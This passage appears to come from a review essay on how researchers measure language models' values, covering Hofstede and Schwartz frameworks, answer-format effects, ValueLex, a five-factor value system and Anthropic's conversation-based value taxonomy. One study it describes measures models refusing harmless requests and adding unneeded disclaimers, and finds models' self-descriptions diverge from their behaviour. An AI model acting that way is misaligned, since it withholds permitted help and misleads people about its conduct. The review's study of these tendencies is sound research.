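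One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. Negru and colleagues prefer another, drawn from the economist Keyu Jin's account of China as a mixture of Confucian and socialist principles with fierce market competition. Respect for a father or an official may be Confucian, while the rejection of inequality in general may be socialist, and a Chinese person could hold both views. In that case DeepSeek and Qwen each reflect a real part of Chinese culture, and the single heading "power distance" makes them look contradictory. Negru and colleagues have no evidence to decide between these explanations. Asking people in China whether they distinguish the two kinds of authority could help settle the question.

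The study's design would have made such a distinction hard to find. Models assigned the statements to Hofstede's headings, so any statement that fitted none of them was excluded. The study used Google Translate for the statements and prompts, and no Chinese speaker checked the result.

### How far the format decides the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' survey answers stay the same when the question format changes in ways that should not matter. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, or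 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

In another test, the models compared pairs of job applications. GPT-4o had rewritten the cover letters so that each pair expressed opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when the researchers asked them to give reasons first, and when the prompt described them as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The shifts were large for long-term orientation.

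Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer like people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. A prompt tuned on half of the questions reduced this to about twice as much, so someone from another country would still have matched the human answers better than the model did.

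Khan and colleagues' last experiment retested a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it had four answer options and no neutral one, but when they added a neutral fifth option, it chose neutral in every comparison. This undermines the claim of a deep bias, but it doesn't prove that the model has no preference, because training may have taught it to choose the neutral option on such questions. All five models in the study now have successors, and Khan and colleagues say their results don't show that such evaluations are invalid in principle.

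Meyer and colleagues looked for a single cause of unreliable profiles. They gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the answers with those of large human samples. Their method relies on reversed items. A test of neuroticism contains both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and an anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If *F* is the average answer to the direct items and *R* the average answer to the reversed ones, then on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3

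$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

An anxious person might average 4 on the direct items and 2 on the reversed ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that leans towards high numbers might average 4 on both, which gives a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A test with only direct items would give both a score of 4.

On the personality test, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models but only 9–16% of the differences between people. Models' answers looked very consistent on tests with few or no reversed items, with alphas of .85 to .96, but on balanced tests alpha fell to zero or below. The proprietary models, including Claude Opus and three GPT-5.4 models, were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

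Meyer and colleagues did not study values, and whether their finding applies to value questionnaires depends on how those are scored. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, since every item describes someone who holds the value in question. Centring subtracts the average answer, which removes a bias that adds the same amount to every answer but not one that varies from item to item. A model that always gives the same number, as five of the 56 did, would get a centred score of zero on every value, which could be mistaken for a perfectly balanced set of values.

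*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives a more favourable account. When researchers repeat the questionnaires, the profiles contain stable information that helps to identify a model, although less so across languages. The study concludes that profiles are neither arbitrary nor independent of the prompt. This is compatible with the results of Meyer and colleagues, who also found that each model's bias is fairly stable. A stable tendency to choose high numbers would help to identify a model without revealing anything about its values.

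### Fourteen instruments

*GYROval* reviews fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models. Five use newly written items, five give models human questionnaires directly, and four draw on existing tests, surveys or item collections. Several rely on Schwartz, Hofstede or the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on one axis from sacred to secular and another from obedience to emancipation. The review calls these three frameworks "mutually non-translatable". For example, a score for self-direction has no fixed position on the axis from sacred to secular. Results from instruments based on different frameworks therefore can't go on one scale, so a researcher's choice of framework limits which studies the results can be compared with.

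According to the review, only three of the fourteen studies report how reliable their scores are. In one of the three, Kovač and colleagues gave 21 models a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The stability of each model's value ranking, measured as a correlation, ranged from .17 to .84, compared with .57 and .66 for people retested years later. Some models were thus more stable than people, while others had hardly any fixed order. Another study in the review asked each question once.

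The new benchmark in the same paper shows that the ranking of models can stay stable even when their average answers change. Twenty models chose between two defensible actions in short scenarios. On average, they chose the secular or emancipative action 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting for a user. The models' rankings still agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperature settings much more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, though models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

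The stable ranking could partly reflect the order of the answer options. In 129 of the 141 items whose direction a word-based check could identify, the secular or emancipative action was the second option, and the main experiment never swapped the order. A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records do not include its size. If some models favour second options, they would rank as more emancipative in every role and language, which would also make the ranking look stable.

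*STONIC* (2026) tests whether different ways of questioning a model agree with each other. It gives 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations, which rate a response, choose between two, or write their own. It was designed to combine the results only if they were reliable and carried over from one format to another. They did not meet this condition, so it keeps a separate profile for each format. *GYROval* found a typical correlation of about .04, across 14 models, between a model's questionnaire answers and the values in its free writing. For understanding how a model will behave with users, this is a more serious problem than sensitivity to wording, since a questionnaire could give perfectly repeatable answers that don't predict what the model writes.

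### Why researchers still import categories

The strongest reason to use an imported list is that it comes with human data. A researcher can place a model among 95,000 survey respondents only because they answered the same questions. A category taken from a model's own output has no human scores until someone writes questions for it and people answer them.

Imported lists also make bad measurements easier to detect because, unlike with a new list, researchers know what pattern to expect. Schwartz's circle predicts which values should go together, so researchers can check whether a model's answers follow it. *GYROval* describes a study by Rozen and colleagues that compared six models with 53,472 people in this way. The models reproduced the human structure only with a particular way of prompting.

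Models have probably seen these questionnaires in training, so they may be repeating typical answers. Rewording the questions reduces that risk but can lose the questionnaires' known properties. Nguyen and Ahmad, also in the *GYROval* review, found that their least stable survey questions became more stable when they restored the original wording.

Han and colleagues developed new items whose value labels still come from human responses. They collected 104 real questions that users had put to chatbots or to other people, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and also filled in a standard Schwartz questionnaire. A reply counts as a measure of tradition, for example, if people who value tradition tend to rate it as similar to their own thoughts. The team applied the same test to samples from two older collections,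 in which annotators or models had judged which values a text expressed, and only 5% and 10% of the labels passed.

Some of their own labels are also uncertain. They tested 520 replies against ten values, or 5,200 pairs, and kept the 549 pairs with a correlation above .3 or below −.3. With 46 raters, chance produces a correlation that large about 4% of the time, so up to about 220 of the 549 could be accidental. Averaging over many replies reduces the effect of these errors.

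An imported theory can also change, as it did in 2012 when Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle more finely, into 19 values. The new list has separate headings for face and humility, and the older list had counted humility under tradition. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses the newer version. Its 959 American respondents answered 57 items, and the researchers used the resulting profiles to represent users with different priorities.

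The refined list includes face, which brings it closer than the original ten values to Bond's survey and the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory. Its value of interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others, resembles part of the inventory's harmony scale. But none of the 19 values is specifically about the exchange of favours, so a model's answers about repaying a debt of kindness would still count towards some other value or towards none.

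## ValueLex and the generative psycho-lexical approach: categories taken from models' own words

Two research teams have tried to build value categories for language models from text that models wrote. Both adapted the lexical approach that psychologists apply to dictionaries. One team asked models for words that describe their values. The other collected models' answers to practical questions and looked for the values behind them. Both methods treat the model as something like an insider, though human categories appear at several points in each.

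### Asking models for their value words

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueLex, a method based on the assumption that any value important to a group of models will show up in their language as a single word. The study used 32 models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of LLaMA 2. It ran each model with a range of settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and counted every combination of model and settings as a separate respondent. That gave 525 respondents, an average of about 16 per model. Psychologists would not usually count repeated interviews with the same person as separate respondents.

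The respondents answered 15 English prompts. Some asked for the words that best represent the model's value system, and one asked what the words would be if the model had such a system. The answers contained 43,884 words. Biedma and colleagues used matching rules and GPT-4 to pick out the value terms, and found 197 different ones.

They then used factor analysis to find terms that tended to appear in the same answers, and refined the groups by meaning. To do this, they converted the words to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and grouped words with similar numbers using a standard method called k-means. Finally, they had GPT-4 name the groups to keep their own biases out of the names. GPT-4 was also one of the respondents and had helped decide which words counted as values.

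| Dimension | Subdimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent, user-oriented | Accuracy, knowledge, helpful, factual |
| Character | Social, idealistic | Friendliness, empathy, altruism, patriotism |
| Integrity | Professional, ethical | Confidentiality, explainability, unbiased, justice |

Biedma and colleagues report that these dimensions do not conflict with one another, whereas in Schwartz's circle achievement conflicts with benevolence. They suggest that models lack the personal motives that make human values conflict. A simpler explanation is that the method could not have revealed a conflict, because a model that lists its values names only things it favours and never has to choose between them.

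In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models dilemmas that forced a choice between opposing Schwartz values, such as a surveillance plan that sets security against self-direction. Conformity had lower priority in these choices than in the same models' questionnaire answers for nine of the ten models, while tradition and benevolence had higher priority for all ten.

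*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a later platform for comparing models' values, uses ValueLex's dimensions as one of its four value systems, on the grounds that human value systems may not transfer well to AI.

### Sanctity, and what training adds

According to Moral Foundations Theory, human moral judgment rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Biedma and colleagues introduce their method with an exchange in which someone asks a language model whether sanctity is important to it. The model answers that it is not, because it has no inherent sacredness, but that accuracy, objectivity and respect are. This is roughly what should happen in an emic interview, where the respondent can reject an imported category and offer others in its place.

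It is only one illustration, though, and the question reminds the model that it is a language model. Eight of the 15 ValueLex prompts contain a similar reminder, such as "as an LLM". A model reminded this way will probably describe what a language model is supposed to be like, which its developers have trained it on.

The best evidence for this is in the same paper, where Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with models before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These 183 respondents produced 11,652 words and 564 different value terms, almost three times as many as the tuned models produced. Their terms included family, faith, marriage and money. An untuned LLaMA model listed happiness, health, religion and friends among its values, while a tuned model, Tulu 2, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. The untuned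 models' terms fell into four groups that resembled Schwartz's two broad contrasts.

Tuning therefore seems to replace much of the human value vocabulary with a narrower one. Biedma and colleagues likewise describe the tuned models' values as reflecting explicit human expectations. Words like "explainability", "unbiased" and "user-friendly" are common in the AI industry, so ValueLex may be a fairly good emic description of what AI developers want from an assistant, based on the models' answers. Pike regarded scholars' categories as the emic categories of one more community, so this probably would not have surprised him.

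### Unfinished sentences

To score individual models on the new dimensions, Biedma and colleagues adapted a test that the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1950, in which people complete sentences such as "My greatest worry is". Such projective tests are based on the idea that people reveal more of themselves in response to something vague than to a direct question.

The team wrote 50 sentence openings and had each model complete them several times. GPT-4 scored every completion on every subdimension, from 0 (conflicts with the value) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (supports it). The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. GPT-4 agreed well with human scorers, with a weighted kappa of .8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

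All the models leaned towards competence. Larger models did so more strongly and scored slightly lower on the other dimensions. Untuned models scored close to neutral, partly because their completions had little to do with values. One continued the word "I" with a question about upgrading computer memory. Baichuan, a tuned Chinese model, completed the same opening with a sentence about liking things "done perfectly, even the little details".

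The sentence openings include "Being transparent", "Feeling empathy", "Patriotism is" and "Knowledge to me is". The team adapted them partly to elicit every dimension ValueLex had found. The test can therefore compare models on those dimensions, but it can't provide independent evidence that the dimensions are the right ones.

### Values behind the answers

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced direct questions about values with a five-step automated analysis of ordinary answers.

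First, a language model extracts short statements that express a value, called perceptions, from a collection of model-written text. One is that art should bring joy rather than financial stress. Then Kaleido, a model that *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) introduced for listing the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, names the values behind each statement. This produced 127,407 value labels, of which 1,183 were distinct.

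In the third step, the researchers removed near-duplicates, keeping whichever of two similar values occurred more often, because they took frequency as a sign of importance. That left 123 values. Frequency also depends on what the questions were about, so with different questions they could have kept a different word.

The team then paired each of 33 instruction-tuned models with each of 21 prompts that told the model what kind of assistant to be, which made 693 subjects. Each subject answered 123 questions, one for each value, in which a user asks for advice. In one example, a user wonders whether to choose a career they love or one that pays well.

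To score the answers they used Generative Psychometrics for Values, a tool from Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. Its scorer is ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 trained to judge whether a statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. For a relevant statement that leans one way, the score is

$$w = P(\text{support}) - P(\text{oppose})$$

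If ValueLlama gives a statement an 85% chance of supporting equality and a 5% chance of opposing it, the statement's score is the difference, .80. A subject's score on equality is the average over all its relevant statements, including those from questions about other values.

ValueLlama classified about 90% of statements correctly in a test with 50 values that it had not seen in training, but its scores agreed poorly with those from an older method that counts value-related words from a dictionary. When its developers scored 791 human-written blogs with both methods, the two scores for the same Schwartz value never correlated above .14. They argue that the dictionary misses values that a writer only implies. This is plausible, but if so, the comparison gives little support to either method.

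The last step was a principal component analysis of the subjects' scores. This resembles factor analysis but finds the combinations of values that account for the most variation, without separating shared variation from noise. The plot of explained variation levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, and the team kept five because their internal consistency was high. They dropped values that did not load clearly, which left 92.

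| Factor | Highest loadings | Number of values | Alpha | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | .96 | Benevolence (.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | .92 | Security (−.78) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | .84 | Security (.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | .76 | Achievement (.66) |
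| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 4 | .72 | Universalism (.47) |

Social responsibility has a high alpha in large part because it contains many values. The average correlation between two of its values, calculated from alpha and the number of values, is about .34, compared with about .39 for rationality. The category is very broad and includes honesty, accuracy, harmony, work-life balance and cultural preservation.

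The five factors of the generative psycho-lexical approach differ from ValueLex's dimensions more than some of the names suggest. In ValueLex, accuracy is the leading example of self-competence, and transparency belongs to integrity. The five-factor system places both under social responsibility, and its self-competence factor covers confidence and recognition. Both lists are presented as coming from models, but they group the same words differently, much as inventories built from Chinese material have different numbers of personality factors.

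### Against Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's system in three ways. The first was confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance:

$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{\Lambda}^{T} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

**X** is a table of scores with a row for each subject and a column for each value. **F** contains each subject's standing on each factor, **Λ** contains the loadings, and **ε** is the part of the scores the factors don't explain. Based on the loadings in the principal component analysis, a subject one standard deviation above average on social responsibility should be about .89 standard deviations above average on equity, but less than .5 above average on cultural preservation.

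The second test was to predict which of two models is safer from their value scores. A simple classifier turns each model's scores into one number, *s*, and the probability that model A is safer than model B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

If *s* is 1.5 for one model and 0.5 for the other, the first has about a 73% probability of being safer. The correct answers came from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark.

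For the third test, the team used about 16,000 pairs of answers to find which value scores distinguished the answers people preferred. They then trained a model to give answers with those scores and measured how helpful and harmless it became.

| Measure | Schwartz, four broad values | Schwartz, ten values | Five new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | .56 | .23 | .68 |
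| RMSEA, a measure of misfit (lower is better) | .10 | .11 | .12 |
| Accuracy in predicting safety | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

The new system does better on most measures, but the structural comparison is weak. A comparative fit index of .68 is far below the usual standard of .90, and RMSEA is slightly better for Schwartz's system. The comparison was also uneven. Ye and colleagues tested Schwartz's theory with words from the 123-value pipeline, such as punctuality and accessibility, instead of items written to measure Schwartz's values. They assigned each word to the Schwartz value with the closest meaning according to an embedding model. They built their own system on half of the data and tested it on the other half, which is good practice, but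 both halves came from the same 33 models.

The result for safety is more interesting, although it rests on only 17 models. The researchers followed a setup in which each test used four models, which make six pairs, so one mistake lowers the score by 17 percentage points. They averaged over 30 random splits to reduce this noise, but the six-point advantage over Schwartz's four broad values is still smaller than the spread of either result.

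Hofstede's dimensions would also have been a stronger rival than Schwartz's system. In their 2024 paper, Ye and colleagues predicted the safety of the same 17 models with 86% accuracy from Hofstede's dimensions and 73% from Schwartz's ten values. The Schwartz figure is almost the same as in the later study, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. If so, an imported list designed for comparing countries predicts safety about as well as the list derived from models.

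Training on the new factors made the model somewhat less harmful and about equally helpful. The team trained the model towards self-competence because the preferred answers scored high on it, but in the safety test self-competence was the factor most strongly linked to unsafe models.

### Are the five factors new?

All five factors overlap highly with Schwartz's values by the .40 rule that researchers applied to Filipino inventories. Each factor correlates at least .47 with one of those values, and a multiple correlation can't be smaller than the largest single correlation that goes into it. Some of this overlap may be artificial, because ValueLlama scored both sets of values.

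Risk-taking is the clearest case. It correlates −.78 with security, −.72 with conformity, and about .60 with both self-direction and stimulation, which closely matches Schwartz's contrast between conservation and openness to change. Ye and colleagues emphasise rationality, which has no correlation of .50 or more with any Schwartz value, and take this as a sign that models differ from people in this respect. Rationality is probably their best candidate for a category that a human value list would miss, but it consists of only four values, and one of them, neutrality, is something developers commonly ask of assistants.

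### Objections to ValueLex

Ye and colleagues argue that ValueLex's direct questions invite socially desirable answers and miss values that a respondent does not think to mention. They searched the ValueLex words for Schwartz's ten values and found nothing close enough in meaning to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They then found all three in answers to their own indirect questions.

This objection is less convincing for hedonism than it first appears. One statement counted as hedonism, about following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects, comes from advice to a user. A model can recommend joy to a person without being guided by joy itself. The same applies to thrill-seeking and to work-life balance, which are both on the final list even though a language model has no working hours. Unlike ValueLex, which records how models describe themselves, the newer generative psycho-lexical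 approach records what models recommend to people.

A single model's profile may differ between kinds of situation. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models behaved when making first-person decisions, giving advice and carrying out tasks. Their profiles were consistent within each kind of situation, with an average correlation of .93 between two halves of the test. The average correlation between different kinds of situation was .76, and between first-person decisions and tasks it was only .63.

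Ye and colleagues also object to the factor analysis, because words that appear in the same list need not be values that rise and fall together. To test this, they matched the ValueLex words to Schwartz's values and calculated how often the values appeared together. Apart from achievement and power, the pattern mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. But Biedma and colleagues had said that models' values do not follow that circle, so the test depends on an assumption they dispute. The objection is still sound, because a list shows only which words a model tends to produce together, and "honesty" and "integrity" could appear together simply because people often write them side by side.

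The strongest criticism concerns the respondents. Changing the temperature makes a model's wording more or less varied but does little to change its values, so the 525 respondents differ much less than one would expect from their number. Ye and colleagues used the 21 prompts to get subjects that really differed.

### Human categories at every step

Those prompts reintroduced Schwartz's categories, because 19 of the 21 correspond to the 19 values in his revised theory. Of the other two, one is the neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant and one is about animal welfare. The value prompts tell the model, for example, to answer as an assistant that desires an exciting life, or one that desires obeying all rules and laws. All 21 come from *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024), which had used them to make models reproduce the human value structure.

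Models follow such instructions readily. Zhang and colleagues had models take the side of someone who favoured a value, then the side of someone who opposed it, and compared both with a neutral question. The scores fell in the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The ValueLex researchers therefore introduced much of the variation among their 693 subjects themselves, along lines that Schwartz had drawn. This makes a factor that contrasts adventure with safety close to what one would expect. They used the prompts because 33 models without them would be far too few to analyse 123 values. The 33 are also not very diverse, since seven are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes.

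The source texts have a similar history:

| Source | How the text came about | Value labels |
|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | Answers to questions adapted from human psychological tests | 37,526 |
| Generative Psychometrics for Values | Model answers collected for the 2024 scoring tool | 62,762 |
| ValueLex | Direct requests for value words | 5,151 |
| BeaverTails | Answers from a collection about AI safety | 21,968 |

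*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) took items for 453 values and traits from 44 human inventories and used a language model to rephrase them as requests for advice. For example, a statement about equal rights became a question about whether to believe in them. The answers for the scoring tool seem to come mostly from questions that GPT-4o wrote about the values in four existing theories, including Schwartz's and Hofstede's. If so, about 79% of the labels come from answers to questions based on human tests or theories. Only 4% come from models that listed their own value words.

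The models that processed the text were trained on similar material. The instructions for extracting statements give universalism and tradition, both from Schwartz's theory, as examples of human values. GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training data from its knowledge of human values, and *Value Kaleidoscope* warns that such data may be limited to the values of majority groups. ValueLlama was trained on the same data and on ValueBench.

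The scorer, ValueLlama, is probably the most serious problem, because the factors depend on which scores correlate. Ye and colleagues suggested in 2024 that ValueLlama gives results in line with theory partly because it has learned which values go together. If it has learned that equity and empathy belong together, it will tend to score an answer about equity as supporting empathy too, and the two values will correlate across subjects regardless of the subjects' own tendencies. Scoring the same answers with a different model, or with human readers, would show how much of the structure comes from ValueLlama.

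Social face, a category that matters in Chinese psychology, illustrates the effects. ValueBench includes an inventory about it, and one of the 21 prompts describes an assistant that wants to protect its public image, but "Face" is not among the 92 values in the final system. Kaleido may have labelled it as something else, or the researchers may have dropped it in filtering or for lack of a clear loading.

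ValueLex borrowed less, since the models supplied the words themselves. But its prompts ask for English words, so Chinese models like Baichuan and GLM could not list a term like *ren qing*. Ye and colleagues also worked only in English and name this as a limitation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) proposes collecting value-related passages in many languages and extracting values such as non-attachment and impermanence from Buddhist texts, but these values would come from human writing rather than from what models say. Research on the values that Claude expresses to its users has since covered 20 languages.

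Even perfectly neutral prompts would not remove the human influence. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied how a small Qwen model internally represents 385 personality scales, such as joyful versus miserable. For each scale, they recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote in the manner of one extreme, then the other, and took the difference. The relationships among these differences correlated .77 with the relationships among traits in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The model's main dimensions were social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had long known from studies of how people judge one another.

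The researchers prompted the model with character names from the ratings. Without names, on a smaller set of traits, the correlation fell from .78 to .64. The study covers only traits and one model, but ValueLex's character and competence categories look much like warmth and competence. Biedma and colleagues called the value system they found non-human, though at least part of it may be the familiar way people judge each other.

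### Can word meanings alone supply the categories?

ValueLex used embeddings to refine its groups. Embeddings could also form the groups by themselves, which takes little compute and requires no questionnaire responses. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, tried this with 2,818 English adjectives from the word lists behind the Big Five. They sorted the words' embeddings into six groups with k-means, the method ValueLex used.

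The groups did not look like personality traits. The most cohesive one contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", so it seems to have formed around negative words, perhaps partly because of their prefixes. The researchers then used the groups to describe about a million Reddit comments. One group accounted for over 83% of the adjectives in most communities, so it was of little use for distinguishing them. A second set of groups, based on the adjectives as they appeared in the comments, did only a little better.

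Fifty adjectives chosen to represent the Big Five distinguished the communities well. Language about conscientiousness was most common in a forum on attention deficit disorder, and language about neuroticism was most common in one on marriage. When the researchers clustered the 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire by meaning, they recovered every trait except extraversion.

The failure may be partly due to the researchers' choice of six groups, which they made by trial and error. Average similarity to the questionnaire items was also close, at .312 for the Big Five and .308 for the first set of groups. Earlier work that they cite had used language-processing methods to recover three of the Big Five from trait words.

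A more basic concern is that embeddings measure how similar two words are in meaning or use, while factor analysis in the lexical tradition tests whether people who rate high on one word also rate high on the other. "Punctual" and "tidy" mean different things, but the same people are often both. "Kind" and "cruel" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close, although few people are both. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem with antonyms by working with opposite poles. A value taxonomy built from embeddings alone would show which words are similar, and a researcher would still need respondents to find out which values go together.

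### Self-description and behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models, 30 times each. Factor analysis produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors had high internal consistency, with alphas of at least .93, and were distinct from the Big Five personality traits.

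Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five factors. Their ratings had an average correlation of .09 with the models' self-descriptions. Only verbosity matched moderately (.40), and that estimate is uncertain because there were only 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

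This is a problem for ValueLex, which builds on models' self-descriptions. It supports the decision of Ye and colleagues to work from ordinary answers, but another of Contreras's findings gives them reason for caution. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with ratings by other language models and only .18 with ratings by people. The self-descriptions and the model ratings may reflect a shared picture of a good assistant, which would make a model's judgment of another model look more accurate than it is. Contreras's study covers behavioural tendencies rather than values, and its items came from topics in AI safety research, so its categories are also those of outsiders who study models.

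Categories can also be derived from behaviour. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives its factors from records of AI agents working on real tasks. The researchers used an existing taxonomy of agents' actions to compute 211 features of their behaviour, and analysed the agents' language separately. They found two factors for actions, planful and deliberate, and four for language: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The correlations between these factors and the models' self-reported Big Five scores averaged .11 in absolute value, and none was statistically significant. Even energetic and extraversion, which seem similar, had a correlation of only .07.

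## Claude's expressed values, from 3,307 terms to four axes in 20 languages

ValueLex collected the words that models use about themselves, and the later generative approach collected answers to questions mostly drawn from human tests and theories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can instead study conversations in which ordinary users chose what to ask. In 2025 its researchers extracted a list of 3,307 values from one week of these conversations. In 2026 they condensed the list and used it to compare three Claude models in 20 languages.

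### How a model labelled the conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from February 2025, about 90% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers, such as naming the capital of France, leave little room for values, so the researchers had a smaller Claude model rate each conversation on a four-point scale for how much judgment it required. They kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the top two levels, which include planning a holiday in Italy and deciding whether to change careers.

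They define a value broadly, as any normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or chooses a response. A reply can therefore express a value without mentioning it. When a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which expresses "personal agency", or using it to build new skills, which expresses "professional growth".

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each conversation and asked which values the assistant had shown. They told it to look for the user's values that the assistant supported, the considerations that the assistant added, and any values implied by the assistant's redirections. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then named each value in one to four words, without a preset list. It named four values per conversation on average, and none in only 1.4% of conversations. To protect users' privacy,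 the researchers counted users' own values only when they were stated explicitly, and found none in 55% of conversations.

No researcher read these conversations. The models left private details out of their labels, the team discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations, and the remaining labels were checked for private information. Because rare labels were discarded, a distinction that matters to a small group of users can be lost from the list before anyone sees it.

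Huang and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a conversation from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A user insisted that Islamic law forbids currency trading and asked for a text saying so. The assistant described the disagreement among scholars and recommended asking a qualified one. The labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". These are all reasonable, but a Muslim reader might connect the advice to *taqlid*, the practice of following a qualified jurist's ruling, whereas "deference to expertise" covers trust in any kind of expert.

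### Five domains

To organise the 3,307 terms, the team converted them to embeddings and used k-means to group them by meaning, much as ValueLex had done. Another Claude model proposed broader headings for the groups and removed duplicates, and each term then went under the heading that suited it best. The team repeated these steps with the headings, then reviewed every group by hand and rewrote unclear or inaccurate names.

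| Domain | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well, efficiency, quality |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic, careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression |

There are five domains because the researchers asked for five. The procedure aims to shrink the list by the same ratio at each level, and with three steps from 3,307 terms to five headings that ratio is

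$$\left(\frac{5}{3307}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.115$$

This would give about 380 groups, then 44, then 5. The actual numbers were 266, 26 and 5, probably because the model merged many headings as duplicates. If the team had asked for eight domains, the table would have about eight rows.

Practical and epistemic values make up over half of all mentions. Huang and colleagues note that few lists of human values include anything like "logical coherence", and suggest that AI systems may need value frameworks of their own. They may be right, but people often use Claude for thinking and writing tasks, and a human consultant handling the same requests might have a similar profile. A fair comparison would require labeling the values that human advisers express.

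They also report that all of Schwartz's values have an equivalent in their taxonomy, but some of the matches are loose. For example, they pair stimulation, which in Schwartz's theory means excitement and novelty, with "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor".

"Helpfulness", "professionalism", "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness" together account for nearly a quarter of all mentions. "Helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Three quarters of the terms, including "filial piety", each appear in less than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120 of the 308,210.

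Other values appeared disproportionately often in certain kinds of conversation, such as "healthy boundaries" when users asked for relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. "Healthy boundaries" is a phrase from English-language therapy and self-help. It may be frequent because Claude advises people to keep some distance from difficult relatives, or because the labeller used a familiar English phrase for slightly different advice.

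Some of the labels also describe the user as much as the model. When Claude supported a value that a user expressed, it expressed the same value itself in about 20% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the label may be "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether such a value belongs to Claude, though it does guide the text.

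### The check on 80 conversations

Six people checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They first thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the model's labels covered these and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of 80 cases (98.8%) and the labels for users' values in 93.8%.

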